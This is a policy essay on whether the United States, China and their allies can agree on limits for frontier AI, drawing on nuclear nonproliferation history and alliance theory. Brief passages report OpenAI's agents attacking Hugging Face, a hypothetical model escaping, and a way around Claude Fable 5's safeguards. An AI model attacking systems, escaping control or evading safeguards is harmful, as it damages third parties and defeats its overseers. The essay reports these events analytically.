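Two countries can both be satisfied with equal numbers of warheads, but three cannot if each wants to match the other two combined. If the countries have a, b and c warheads, the first needs a ≥ b + c and the second needs b ≥ a + c. Adding these conditions gives 0 ≥ 2c, so the third country can have no warheads. In practice a nuclear power may be satisfied with enough weapons to retaliate, but a government that fears its rivals will act together has a reason to ask for more.

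On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin held their countries' first three-way summit, in Shenzhen, China. They declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", words that Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev had used in 1985, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms-control negotiations. China has consistently refused three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two.

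Three-way limits might be a little easier to agree on for AI, since a country may need to match only its strongest rival, not all of them combined. But a country that is behind seems likely to resist a freeze whether there are two parties or three, as the Soviet Union did in the 1960s and China does today.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

The US-China talks on AI are the closest thing to a direct test of whether two AI powers can agree. Trump said he and Xi discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*, 2026). A few days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue (SCMP, 2026).

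Trump lowered expectations before his second summit with Xi, in Washington in September. He said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But Xi called for safeguards at the summit.

The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

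Neither statement limits what either country may build. As the Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out, the announcement also gave no starting date for the channel and did not define an incident or specify what information each side would have to share.

Trump explained his reluctance in terms of relative gains. He told reporters that China wanted to halt American progress because the United States was far ahead, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. A president who thought this way would see even a limit that slowed both countries equally as a loss, because the leading country would be giving up more.

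### What the incident channel would need

A hotline between two leaders needs little more than equipment and translators. An AI incident channel is more complicated because the first people to learn of an incident will usually work for a company. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its major AI companies report serious incidents to domestic authorities. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

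Triolo thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, and gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. A rule limited to such harm might not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

That attack also shows how late a warning could come. It began on 11 July, but OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to the technical report it published in August. During those nine days, Washington and Beijing could not have exchanged a useful warning, even with a perfect communication channel.

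A warning might also reveal something about a country's most advanced systems. If an American official reported that an unreleased model had escaped, Beijing would learn that the model existed and roughly what it could do. Triolo said that whether the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Fear of losing ground to the other side can therefore limit even an agreement that seems to help both.

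### Human control of military decisions

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue, and that the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The meeting had a different outcome.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, shortly before Putin joined them. The next day, Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. He called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story.

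The published Chinese account is less specific. Global Times (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reported that Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it did not report an agreement on military decisions. The White House had not yet published its account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reviewed the summit. Bessent is therefore the main source for the claim that there is a military agreement.

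In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent described the later understanding accurately, it goes further and covers all major military operations.

It would also be very hard to check. American satellites could see the radar station at Krasnoyarsk, but they can't see whether a Chinese officer approved an attack or merely watched a screen while software chose the target. Having only one rival to monitor is little help if compliance can't be observed. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Neither has said publicly which operations count as major or how much a person must do.

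Both militaries may have wanted this anyway, since commanders generally like to decide for themselves when to start a war. An agreement can still be useful, because each side might otherwise automate its decisions for fear that the other already had.

### Where "minimum guardrails" came from

Some reports suggested that the leaders had also agreed on general limits for AI, as in the BigGo Finance headline *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC.

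HuffPost Greece, citing Reuters, reported Trump as saying that he and Xi thought it was good to have at least minimal guardrails. When the interviewer asked what that meant, Trump replied that they had not gone into definitions. The Chinese account relayed by Global Times does not use the term. Trump was describing a shared opinion, and there is no published list of guardrails that either country has promised to adopt.

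He told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, CNA reported.

### Easy agreement or small agreement?

In six months, the two governments went from a first conversation to a dialogue, a planned incident channel and, according to Bessent, a principle on military AI. Larger groups have struggled to keep the support of both leading powers. China and the United States both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, along with 26 other countries and the European Union, but it was very general. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a plan for military AI that included human control over nuclear weapons, but China did not. Two months later, Xi accepted the principle of human control over nuclear weapons in a meeting with Biden. In February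 2025, China signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit, but the United States refused to.

This supports Oye on one point, because China agreed with one government on something it had not endorsed when sixty were involved. But nothing the two powers have agreed on requires either country to delay a model, use less computing power or admit an inspector.

They have made no such progress on chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. China threatened countermeasures. Trump has suggested that China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. This would allow American sales and Chinese gains as long as the gap remains, which is what a government concerned with relative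 gains would want.

Consistent with Powell's reasoning, the two sides have agreed on things that neither could turn into a military advantage and made little progress on things that either could. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may already be close to the limit of what the two countries can agree on. He says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

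Some of this is due to Trump's own views rather than to there being only two powers. He also opposes rules negotiated by many countries, and he rejected limits on American companies even when their own executives asked for them. Two powers might agree on more under a different president, and a third AI power might not change Trump's mind.

The two sides also don't negotiate as single parties. Bessent has publicly complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict certain chip exports, and the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that China sees a fight inside the American government and doesn't really know whom to talk to. She thought a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably made AI safety talks less likely. A negotiation between two countries can therefore involve many people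 able to block it, including officials, legislators and the companies that would have to report incidents.

The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In Shenzhen they promised to write an "action plan" for the whole relationship, which could get the incident channel working. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic short-term aim was for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

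The Cold War hotline was similarly modest, and limits on missiles followed nine years later. Governments may not have that much time to agree on limits for AI. If the computing power used to train frontier models kept growing at the rate Epoch AI estimated, it would be about two million times greater after nine years, though growth will probably slow long before then.

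## Can bloc leaders stop their allies' dangerous programmes?

A limit on frontier AI that bound only the United States and China would achieve little if their allies could continue the banned work, so each leader would have to restrain its own side. The United States made Britain withdraw from Suez in 1956, but that invasion was public, whereas an ally can hide a weapons programme for years and call it peaceful research if discovered. The closest precedents are the American efforts to keep South Korea and Taiwan from building nuclear weapons.

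### South Korea and the French plant

In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. President Park Chung-hee doubted that the rest would stay, and in the early 1970s he started a secret nuclear weapons programme, the 890 Project. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) collects the declassified American records of what followed.

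By November 1974 aides to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, were reporting that Park had told Korean journalists he wanted atomic bombs by 1977. They also knew that South Korea was negotiating to buy a French reprocessing plant, which would separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. Running without interruption, the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs.

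Other suppliers helped Washington narrow Park's options. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, pressed Seoul to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it did so in April 1975. Seoul then accepted that it could not reprocess American fuel without American consent. A French official said France would not mind losing its own sale if the manufacturer got its costs back.

The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked South Korea to cancel the contract and warned that the deal was putting an American reactor loan at risk. The government refused in September 1975 and again in October. Its ministers said the plant was only for study and asked why Washington let Japan buy a much larger one.

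In November 1975, two of Kissinger's senior advisers, Habib and Lord, wrote in *Korean Reprocessing* that Seoul seemed to think the Americans were bluffing. They proposed explicitly warning Seoul that Washington would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for the Kori-2 reactor, but they ruled out threatening the security relationship. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, the United States did eventually threaten to break the alliance.

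On 14 January 1976 South Korea's deputy prime minister asked Sneider for more time. Sneider replied that after a visit by American officials later that month, there would be no more talks until Seoul decided to cancel, according to his telegram, which the State Department (1976) forwarded to its embassy in Canada. The deputy prime minister was also worried about the Canadian reactor, because the agreement had to be signed by 26 January and Canada might refuse to sign while the French contract stood. South Korea gave up the plant that month. Kissinger later agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had dealt a "knockout blow" (History News Network, *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*).

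The threat to the loan was believable because the administration had little control over it. Members of Congress had already postponed hearings on the money, according to a 1975 State Department telegram. The threat to the alliance was believable because Nixon had withdrawn troops before, and because South Vietnam, another American ally, had collapsed in the spring of 1975. But those events were also why Park wanted a bomb. An ally is most likely to believe a threat of abandonment when it already has good reason to arm itself.

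Choi and Lee (2024), in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, argue that Park was willing to stop in return for concessions even before January 1976 and held out for more. President Ford assured him that American troops and tactical nuclear weapons would stay. Choi and Lee also think that Washington would have found it much harder to succeed without Canada. Park still did not suspend the wider weapons programme until December 1976, according to a CIA report that the Nautilus Institute reviewed.

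### Taiwan's broken promise

Taiwan had wanted nuclear weapons since China tested one in 1964. A decade later, the CIA concluded that Taiwan was running its nuclear programme "with a weapon option clearly in mind" and could build a device in about five years, according to the Taipei Times (1999). Under American pressure, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised in September 1976 that Taiwan would not reprocess spent fuel.

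The following year, international inspectors found that Taiwan had tried to use spent fuel outside its research reactor, in breach of the rules (The Diplomat, 2016). American officials secretly confronted Taipei in 1976, 1977 and 1978, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*. They insisted that Taiwan dismantle its plutonium facilities and return US-supplied plutonium (Institute for Science and International Security). By April 1977, President Carter's national security adviser had told him that Taiwan had closed a key laboratory and dropped a heavy-water reactor project (Taipei Times, 2007).

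Washington's most direct threat was to end nuclear cooperation, which would have left Taiwan's new power stations without American fuel. Taiwan also depended on American weapons and a defence treaty. Taiwan had reason to take any warning seriously because the United States was already moving towards recognising the government in Beijing.

But the pressure did not last, and in the 1980s Taiwan secretly began work on another plutonium plant. According to a document held by the National Security Archive, Taiwan wanted to be able to build a bomb within a few months, probably too quickly for Washington or Beijing to intervene. Washington learned of this from Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear engineer and CIA informant, and took him out of Taiwan in January 1988. By March, Taiwan had stopped building the plant and shut down its research reactor.

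Taiwan still relied on the United States for weapons and reactor fuel, so Washington could probably stop the programme without a new threat, but it needed evidence of the programme first. Twelve years of leverage had not stopped Taiwan from trying again, and without Chang the second attempt might have succeeded.

### France, Israel and China

The United States refused to help France build an atomic bomb, but France tested one in 1960. In the mid-1960s the United States also withheld powerful computers that French weapons laboratories wanted. France responded with the Plan Calcul, a state programme to build up its own computer industry, and tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968.

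In 1963 President Kennedy warned Israel that refusing to let Americans inspect its reactor at Dimona could seriously jeopardise American support. Israel allowed visits but hid its underground reprocessing plant, which France had supplied along with the reactor. In 1969 President Nixon in effect agreed to tolerate an arsenal that Israel did not announce.

The Soviet Union promised China a sample atomic bomb in 1957, withdrew the offer in 1959 and recalled its advisers in 1960. China tested its own bomb in 1964. Soviet engineers had already helped build much of what China needed, so Moscow had little aid left to withhold after they left.

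| Country | What the leader could withhold | Where else the country could turn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Reactor loans, fuel, troops | France and Canada, but both cooperated with Washington | Cancelled the plant in 1976 |
| Taiwan | Reactor fuel, weapons | Few suppliers willing to anger both Washington and Beijing | Stopped, restarted in secret, stopped again in 1988 |
| France | Technical help, computers | Its own scientists and industry | Tested a bomb in 1960 |
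| Israel | Weapons, political support | France | Built an undeclared arsenal |
| China | Designs, equipment, advisers | Its own scientists, using earlier Soviet help | Tested a bomb in 1964 |

### Which threats work?

In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy studies how the United States kept West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons between 1954 and 1969. Gerzhoy argues that the stronger state may have to threaten to withdraw its protection to stop an ally from acquiring a bomb, whereas many scholars had assumed that an ally under American protection would not want one. The threat works only if the ally depends heavily on that protection and expects to keep it by complying.

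Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, puts more weight on sanctions. He argues that most countries that depend on the United States never start a weapons programme, because they expect sanctions if they do. Those that start one either have little to lose or have underestimated the risk, and only the second group is likely to back down. Laws that Congress passed in 1976 and 1977 made American sanctions more predictable by cutting off aid to countries that traded in the most sensitive nuclear technology.

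Alexander Lanoszka, who compared West Germany, Japan and South Korea, is more sceptical about what alliances can do. He thinks it is easier to keep an ally from wanting nuclear weapons, mainly by stationing troops on its territory, than to stop a programme that has begun. Threatening to withdraw those troops may confirm the fear that started the programme. He therefore expects economic and technological pressure to work better than military threats.

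South Korea's behaviour in 1975 seems to support Gerzhoy, since Seoul refused to cancel when only the loan was at risk and gave way after Washington linked the alliance to the issue. But Canada's deadline fell in the same weeks, and Ford was also offering reassurance, so this case alone can't show which of these changed Seoul's mind. All three scholars would agree that, for pressure to work, the ally has to need something from the bloc leader that it can't easily get elsewhere.

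### A bargain between two leaders

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) offers a different explanation of why so few countries have nuclear weapons. It describes the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as collusion between the superpowers, in which each kept its own side from acquiring nuclear weapons on the understanding that the other would do the same.

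An example shows why a leader might not restrain its ally alone. Suppose a leader gains 1 unit if its own ally gets the bomb, because the ally can then do more to defend itself, and loses 3 if the rival's ally gets one. Each leader ends up at −2 if neither restrains its ally, and at 0 if both do. But a leader that acts alone ends up at −3 while its rival gains 1, so each will restrain its ally only if it can see the other doing the same. The treaty's inspections let both superpowers check this.

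The treaty fits this account. The Soviet Union badly wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, and the treaty took shape after the United States gave up plans for a shared NATO nuclear force. Choi and Lee note that the French called the treaty a façade behind which the superpowers kept control of nuclear weapons. In the Korean case, the White House advisers Lodal and Elliott wrote in *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing* that they expected North Korea to ask its own allies for the same capability if the South built its reprocessing plant. So when one bloc leader restrained its allies, it became easier for the other to restrain its own.

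But Washington also had reasons of its own to stop Park. A South Korean bomb might have drawn the United States into another Asian war, or encouraged other countries in the region to build their own. If an ally's bomb would also harm the bloc leader, the leader will try to prevent it whatever its rival does. Collusion with the rival helps, but it is then only part of the explanation.

The bargain was also vulnerable to suppliers outside it. France did not join the treaty until 1992, and in the mid-1970s it was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to both South Korea and Pakistan. Each such supplier is another government the leaders have to persuade. Two tight camps would leave fewer independent suppliers, which is an advantage as long as the leaders want to limit the spread of the technology.

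### Eighteen days without Mythos and Fable

In one respect, a bloc leader has more control over AI than it had over nuclear technology. It can refuse to sell advanced chips, as it once refused to sell reactors, but it can also cut off foreign customers who use chips in American data centres or run their software on American models. A company can stop providing these services within hours.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer in response. According to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order was the first known use of American export controls against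 a particular frontier model.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were versions of the same system. Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at exploiting software vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 had extra safeguards to make it suitable for the public. Gold (2026) of CNN reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had found a way around those safeguards. Anthropic called the method simple and said other companies' models had similar weaknesses. In late June the government let about 100 American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks and deal with them (*US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, Engadget, 2026).

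Washington needed more than a year to stop South Korea's plant. In 2026, a single order ended access to Mythos for users in every allied country on the same day. But the order was crude, since it also cut off Americans, and it did not target any ally's AI programme. A foreign company that loses Mythos loses a tool, but a foreign developer could keep training its own models on chips it already owns.

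Cutting off an ally's access may also weaken this power. An ally that has lost access once has a reason to build its own models or find another supplier, as France did with computers in the 1960s. Habib and Lord conceded in 1975 that other countries' willingness to sell nuclear technology reduced American leverage. Chinese developers already give away the weights of capable models, so customers would still have models to use under an American ban. Washington's threat still carries the most force at the frontier, where the alternatives are weaker.

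Finding a dangerous programme may be easier in some ways than it was in Taiwan. Training a frontier model takes a great many chips, and the companies that sell or rent them keep records. Judging what the chips are for is harder. In 1975 one State Department bureau doubted how far Washington could press Seoul over a small plant that might have had a peaceful purpose. An ally accused of breaking an AI limit would have an even better excuse, because the same data centre can train a medical system or a cyberweapon.

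### The leaders' own programmes

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails most clearly when the most dangerous programme belongs to the bloc's leader. Washington could stop South Korea because it was much stronger and supplied things Park needed. No American ally has that kind of power over Washington, and no member of WAICO has it over Beijing.

If American and Chinese developers accounted for nine-tenths of the risk of losing control of an AI system, perfectly restraining everyone else would remove only a tenth of it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a similar gap, because it let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. Many countries could tolerate that because deterrence gave both superpowers a strong reason not to use those weapons. But deterrence doesn't protect a developer from a system that its own staff can't control.

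The allies that supply chips and chipmaking equipment have some influence, but they rely on American protection, so a threat to withhold supplies could hurt them more than it hurt Washington. None of them has made such a threat over AI safety.

Washington can restrain American companies. It did so with the June order, and Gold reported that the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners. Both measures dealt with who could use a finished model, but neither stopped a company from training the next one. They also depended entirely on American officials. Foreign governments had no vote on whether Fable 5 was safe enough to return, even though their citizens had lost access to it.

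An ally told to stop its frontier work would probably ask why OpenAI could continue. South Korea's ministers asked a similar question about Japan, and Sneider thought the unequal treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw". Washington prevailed because Park needed its protection, but an ally that resents such treatment has a reason to try again in secret.

### When leaders help their allies

Bloc leaders also give their allies dangerous technology. The United States shared nuclear weapon designs with Britain after 1958, and Soviet engineers helped China's nuclear programme. American programmes to promote civilian nuclear power trained South Korean scientists, some of whom later wanted a reprocessing plant. A two-bloc world could therefore spread AI capability further than one in which each power armed only itself.

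How much control a bloc leader keeps over an ally depends on what it supplies. South Korea's reactors needed regular deliveries of fuel, which Washington could stop. The French plant would have let Seoul make plutonium without anyone's permission. Similarly, Washington could cut off an ally's access to an AI model run in an American data centre, but it would have much less control over an ally that had a copy of the model's weights and enough chips to run and improve it.

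An ally may well insist on the second kind of help, especially after June 2026. A bloc leader that needs the ally's minerals, factories or votes will find it hard to refuse, and harder still when the blocs are competing for members. Kazakhstan, which belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, could show Beijing the American conditions for using a model and ask for better ones.

A leader may not want to hold an ally back. Park's bomb would have made him less dependent on the United States and added little to American strength, but a British or Japanese frontier AI programme might help the American side stay ahead of China. Washington would therefore have a reason to encourage such a programme even if its safety work was poor. China has a similar reason to help its partners build on Chinese models. The kind of bargain Coe and Vaynman describe would require both governments to fear the spread of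 frontier AI more than they value what their allies can add to the race.

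## Do allies drag each other into danger or leave the work to others?

Washington could stop South Korea's nuclear programme because South Korea was the more dependent ally. When allies need each other about equally, neither can easily restrain the other, and one may pull the other into a war. Allies can also make the opposite error, each leaving a common danger for others to deal with. Waltz thought that a world of several great powers was prone to both errors, but his theory did not predict which would occur.

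Christensen and Snyder (1990) argue in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* that states choose between chain-ganging and buck-passing based on whether they think attackers or defenders have the advantage. Chain-ganging means following a reckless ally into war because losing that ally would be too dangerous. Buck-passing means leaving others to meet a threat. If conquest looks quick, a state promises help in advance and sends it at once, because its ally could otherwise be beaten before help arrives. If conquest looks slow, a state can wait, because its ally can probably hold out alone and even a victorious attacker will end up exhausted.

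### 1914 and 1938

During the 1911 Morocco crisis, Russia gave France only lukewarm support against Germany. French leaders concluded that losing Russia was a greater danger than being drawn into its quarrels in the Balkans. Russian planners came to fear that Germany would defeat France within weeks and then turn east. So in August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before its army had finished mobilising, and the Germans surrounded and destroyed a force of 100,000 men at Tannenberg. Britain, protected by the Channel, at first committed only about four divisions.

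Leaders in the 1930s remembered the trenches and expected another slow war. During the Munich crisis of September 1938, Germany would have needed most of its army to defeat Czechoslovakia, leaving France with a seven-to-one advantage in the west, where Germany's fortifications had only 517 bunkers. France did not fight. It declared war a year later, largely because Britain was by then willing to send an army, but the fortifications now had 11,283 bunkers. Stalin expected France and Britain to hold out for a long time without him. When France collapsed in 1940, he complained, "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?"

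According to Christensen and Snyder, governments were almost exactly wrong both times, greatly underestimating the strength of defence in 1914 and of attack by the late 1930s.

The theory rests mainly on these two cases, and the beliefs did not always come before the policy. In 1938 General Gamelin, the French chief of staff, told French politicians that an attack on the German fortifications would be long and bloody, but told the British prime minister that a joint attack would surely succeed. He seems to have chosen his estimate to suit his audience. Christensen and Snyder accept that French leaders partly used the strength of defence as an excuse to leave the fighting to others, though they think the leaders also sincerely believed that defence was strong.

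### Why two self-sufficient powers escape both errors

A self-sufficient superpower can refuse to follow an ally into war, as the United States did at Suez. It also can't leave the other superpower to an ally, because no ally is strong enough. Christensen and Snyder therefore expect that when there are two such powers, neither will be dragged into war by its allies or leave the work to them, whether attack or defence seems to have the advantage.

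They call bipolarity "an ameliorator rather than a panacea", since domestic politics and bad ideas can still mislead a government. They also disagree with Waltz, who considered overreaction the typical fault of two-power rivalry. In their view, a self-sufficient power should spend no more on defending an ally than the ally is worth to it, and the superpowers' costlier interventions came mostly from misperception and domestic politics.

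This argument applies to two powers, not two camps. In 1914 Europe had two tight alliances whose main members depended on one another, and the theory predicts that allies in that position will drag each other into war (chain-ganging). Two AI camps whose leaders depended on their allies would be closer to 1914 than to the Cold War.

### Did chain-ganging cause the First World War?

Tierney (2011), in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?*, argues that the theory of chain-ganging is logically flawed and that chain-ganging did not start even the war of 1914, its standard example. In a passage quoted in a student essay on the site E-IR, he describes the theory as a story about two allies, a dove and a hawk. The dove cannot threaten to stay out of a war because its own security would collapse without the hawk. The hawk knows this and behaves recklessly.

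Germany and Austria-Hungary do not fit this story well. Germany had turned down an Austrian request for military support during the First Balkan War of 1912–13, so it could refuse its ally. In July 1914 it chose to promise support. Christensen and Snyder's own article also contains some evidence that France was not a reluctant partner. In November 1912 the French defence minister complained to a Russian attaché that Russia was responding too weakly to Austria.

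Christensen and Snyder replied in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914* that they had never tried to explain why wars begin, only why European wars spread across the whole continent. This answers part of Tierney's criticism, but it also narrows the theory. Tight alliances may turn a small war into a large one without making war more likely. Wayman found that tighter alliances went with more war in the twentieth century, which is consistent with this because his measure of war also rises when more states join a war.

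If Christensen and Snyder are right, American alliances in Asia would matter most once a crisis with China had begun, when they could determine whether a clash over Taiwan also involved Japan, South Korea and Australia.

### Can a bloc restrain its fastest developer?

Christensen and Snyder wrote about armies. *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific* (Richey, 2020) applies their theory to present-day American alliances. Extending it to AI developers is an inference that needs some care.

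When developers in a bloc have to match the pace of the most aggressive one, they are responding to ordinary competition rather than being dragged along by an ally they depend on. If Anthropic releases a model early, OpenAI may hurry to keep its customers, but Anthropic's failure would not leave OpenAI defenceless and would probably benefit it.

A closer parallel is a government that depends on one company for its lead over the other bloc. Suppose the best American developer is six months ahead of China and the second-best is one month behind China. If Washington halts the leader over a safety problem, the United States loses its lead, and the company knows this. If the second-best developer were instead five months ahead of China, Washington could halt the leader and lose only one month of the American lead.

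A bloc's government may be freer to stop any one AI developer if the bloc has several strong ones, even though close competitors take less care in race models. Washington might have hesitated to issue its June order against Anthropic if no other American company had been at the frontier. A merged national project would permanently leave the government with only one frontier developer.

### Taiwan's chips

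The United States' dependence on Taiwan is a more literal case. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the leading AI chips for American designers such as Nvidia, mostly in Taiwan. Some people call this a "silicon shield" because it gives the United States a strong reason to protect the island. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* considers whether it could become an "AI shield". The same dependence could also be a chain that pulls the United States into a war, though this is an inference from Christensen and Snyder's theory.

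Estimates of this dependence vary with which chips count as advanced. Stimson Center puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips, which do the computing in AI systems, at about 90 per cent. The German broadcaster DW says that TSMC makes over 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, but that share isn't all Taiwan's, because TSMC also has a working plant in Arizona. Using a broader definition, a researcher quoted by Taipei Times in 2023 put Taiwan's share of three recent generations of chips at 80 per cent and expected it to fall to 66 per cent by 2026.

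The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has compared factory capacity for a much broader category of chips, including some that are several generations old. In September 2025 Taiwan could process about 1.55 million wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month, the United States 0.84 million and China 0.39 million. Plants under construction or planned would bring Taiwan to 2.02 million and the United States to 1.46 million, raising American capacity from 54 to 72 per cent of Taiwan's. The OECD treats such figures as rough indicators, and they understate how much both the United States and China depend on Taiwan for leading AI chips.

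The most advanced production will take longer to move. According to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, TSMC told investors in October 2026 that its second Arizona plant would start volume production in the third quarter of 2027. It also plans 13 new plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years.

The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40 per cent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term, and Trump has spoken of a 50 per cent market share. TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026) reported the reply of Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, that the United States could never match the 16 plants TSMC is building or planning in Taiwan. His count includes plants that package finished chips. According to 聯合新聞網's *SEMI美洲總裁：美最先進半導體占比至2030年代末上看4成*, Joe Stockunas of the industry association SEMI thinks the American share of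 the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity might reach 40 per cent by the end of the 2030s. Kung has a national interest in making Taiwan look irreplaceable, and Stockunas speaks for an industry that wants larger tax credits, but both expect American dependence on Taiwan to last for years.

The United States would depend on other countries even if it had a complete set of chip factories. The factories would still need Dutch machines, and AI chips need memory as well as logic. South Korea has the most capacity for ordinary memory chips, nearly twice as much as second-place China.

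### Would Taiwan pull Washington into a war?

If a war stopped production in Taiwan, the AI chips already in American data centres would keep working. Suppose the American stock would otherwise have tripled in a year, and a tenth of the new chips would have come from outside Taiwan. The stock would then grow to only 1.2 times its original size instead of 3 times. American developers could still run their existing models, but they would have only 40 per cent of the computing power they had expected.

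Washington's response would depend on how much harm it thought a delay would do. An administration that believed a lost year would decide the AI race might fight immediately, much as Russia rushed to save France. One that expected AI to spread gradually might decide it had time to build factories elsewhere. A war would also hurt Chinese developers that use TSMC-made chips in foreign data centres, though China could still make its own less advanced chips.

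Taiwan doesn't fit the theory's reckless ally well, because it would be the first to suffer in a war. It also has had no defence treaty with the United States since 1980, so Washington could legally stay out. A Taiwanese government that counted on American help because of its chips might instead make the mistake of buck-passing, by spending too little on its own defence.

Building more chips at home would make the United States less dependent on Taiwan, but it would also weaken Taiwan's protection. By Christensen and Snyder's reasoning, a self-sufficient United States would be less willing to go to war over the island. This could make a war between the two leading AI powers less likely, but it could also make China more tempted to attack Taiwan.

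None of China's partners is a comparable supplier, so China has less reason to follow one of them into war. But it isn't self-sufficient either, because it is short of advanced chips.

### Who pays for safety?

Safety research, testing of new models and checks on whether countries keep an agreement can all benefit people who did not contribute to them, which makes buck-passing tempting. Christensen and Snyder do not discuss such work, but economists have long studied the same problem under the name of public goods.

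Suppose a piece of safety research costs 3 units and prevents 10 units of expected damage, spread equally across the countries at risk. With two countries, each saves 5, so either would gain by paying for the research alone. With five, each saves only 2, so none will pay for it alone, although together they would gain 7.

A catastrophe might not divide up like this, because losing control of a powerful AI system could ruin every country completely. Suppose instead that each country would lose 10, and that a single project costing 2 would protect them all. Each would rather pay than see nobody pay, but would prefer that somebody else did. If they cannot agree on who should pay, each has a reason to pay only when there is at least a 20 per cent chance that all the others will hold back. When every country behaves alike, this gives the following results:

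| Countries that would benefit | Chance that each one pays | Chance that nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

The work is about four times as likely to go undone with ten countries as with two, even though more countries could do it. This supports the case for two blocs if each acts as a single party. But the members of a bloc can also leave the work to one another, so grouping ten countries into two blocs does not by itself solve the problem.

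Real countries also differ in how much they have at stake. In the research example, a country will pay whenever it would suffer more than 30 per cent of the damage, however many small countries also benefit. The United States might fund safety work that helps a hundred other countries, much as it has paid a large share of NATO's costs. Adding small countries that benefit does little harm, but splitting the largest stake among several equal powers could leave nobody willing to pay.

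Some safety work also benefits whoever does it. A developer that tests its own model can avoid an embarrassing failure and keep its customers. A developer that finds a method for making any AI system controllable would capture less of the benefit, because the method would also help its competitors. Checking whether other countries obey a treaty brings a government little commercial reward, and it may hope that another government will do the checking and take the blame for making any accusation. Buck-passing is therefore likely to be worse for verification than for product testing.

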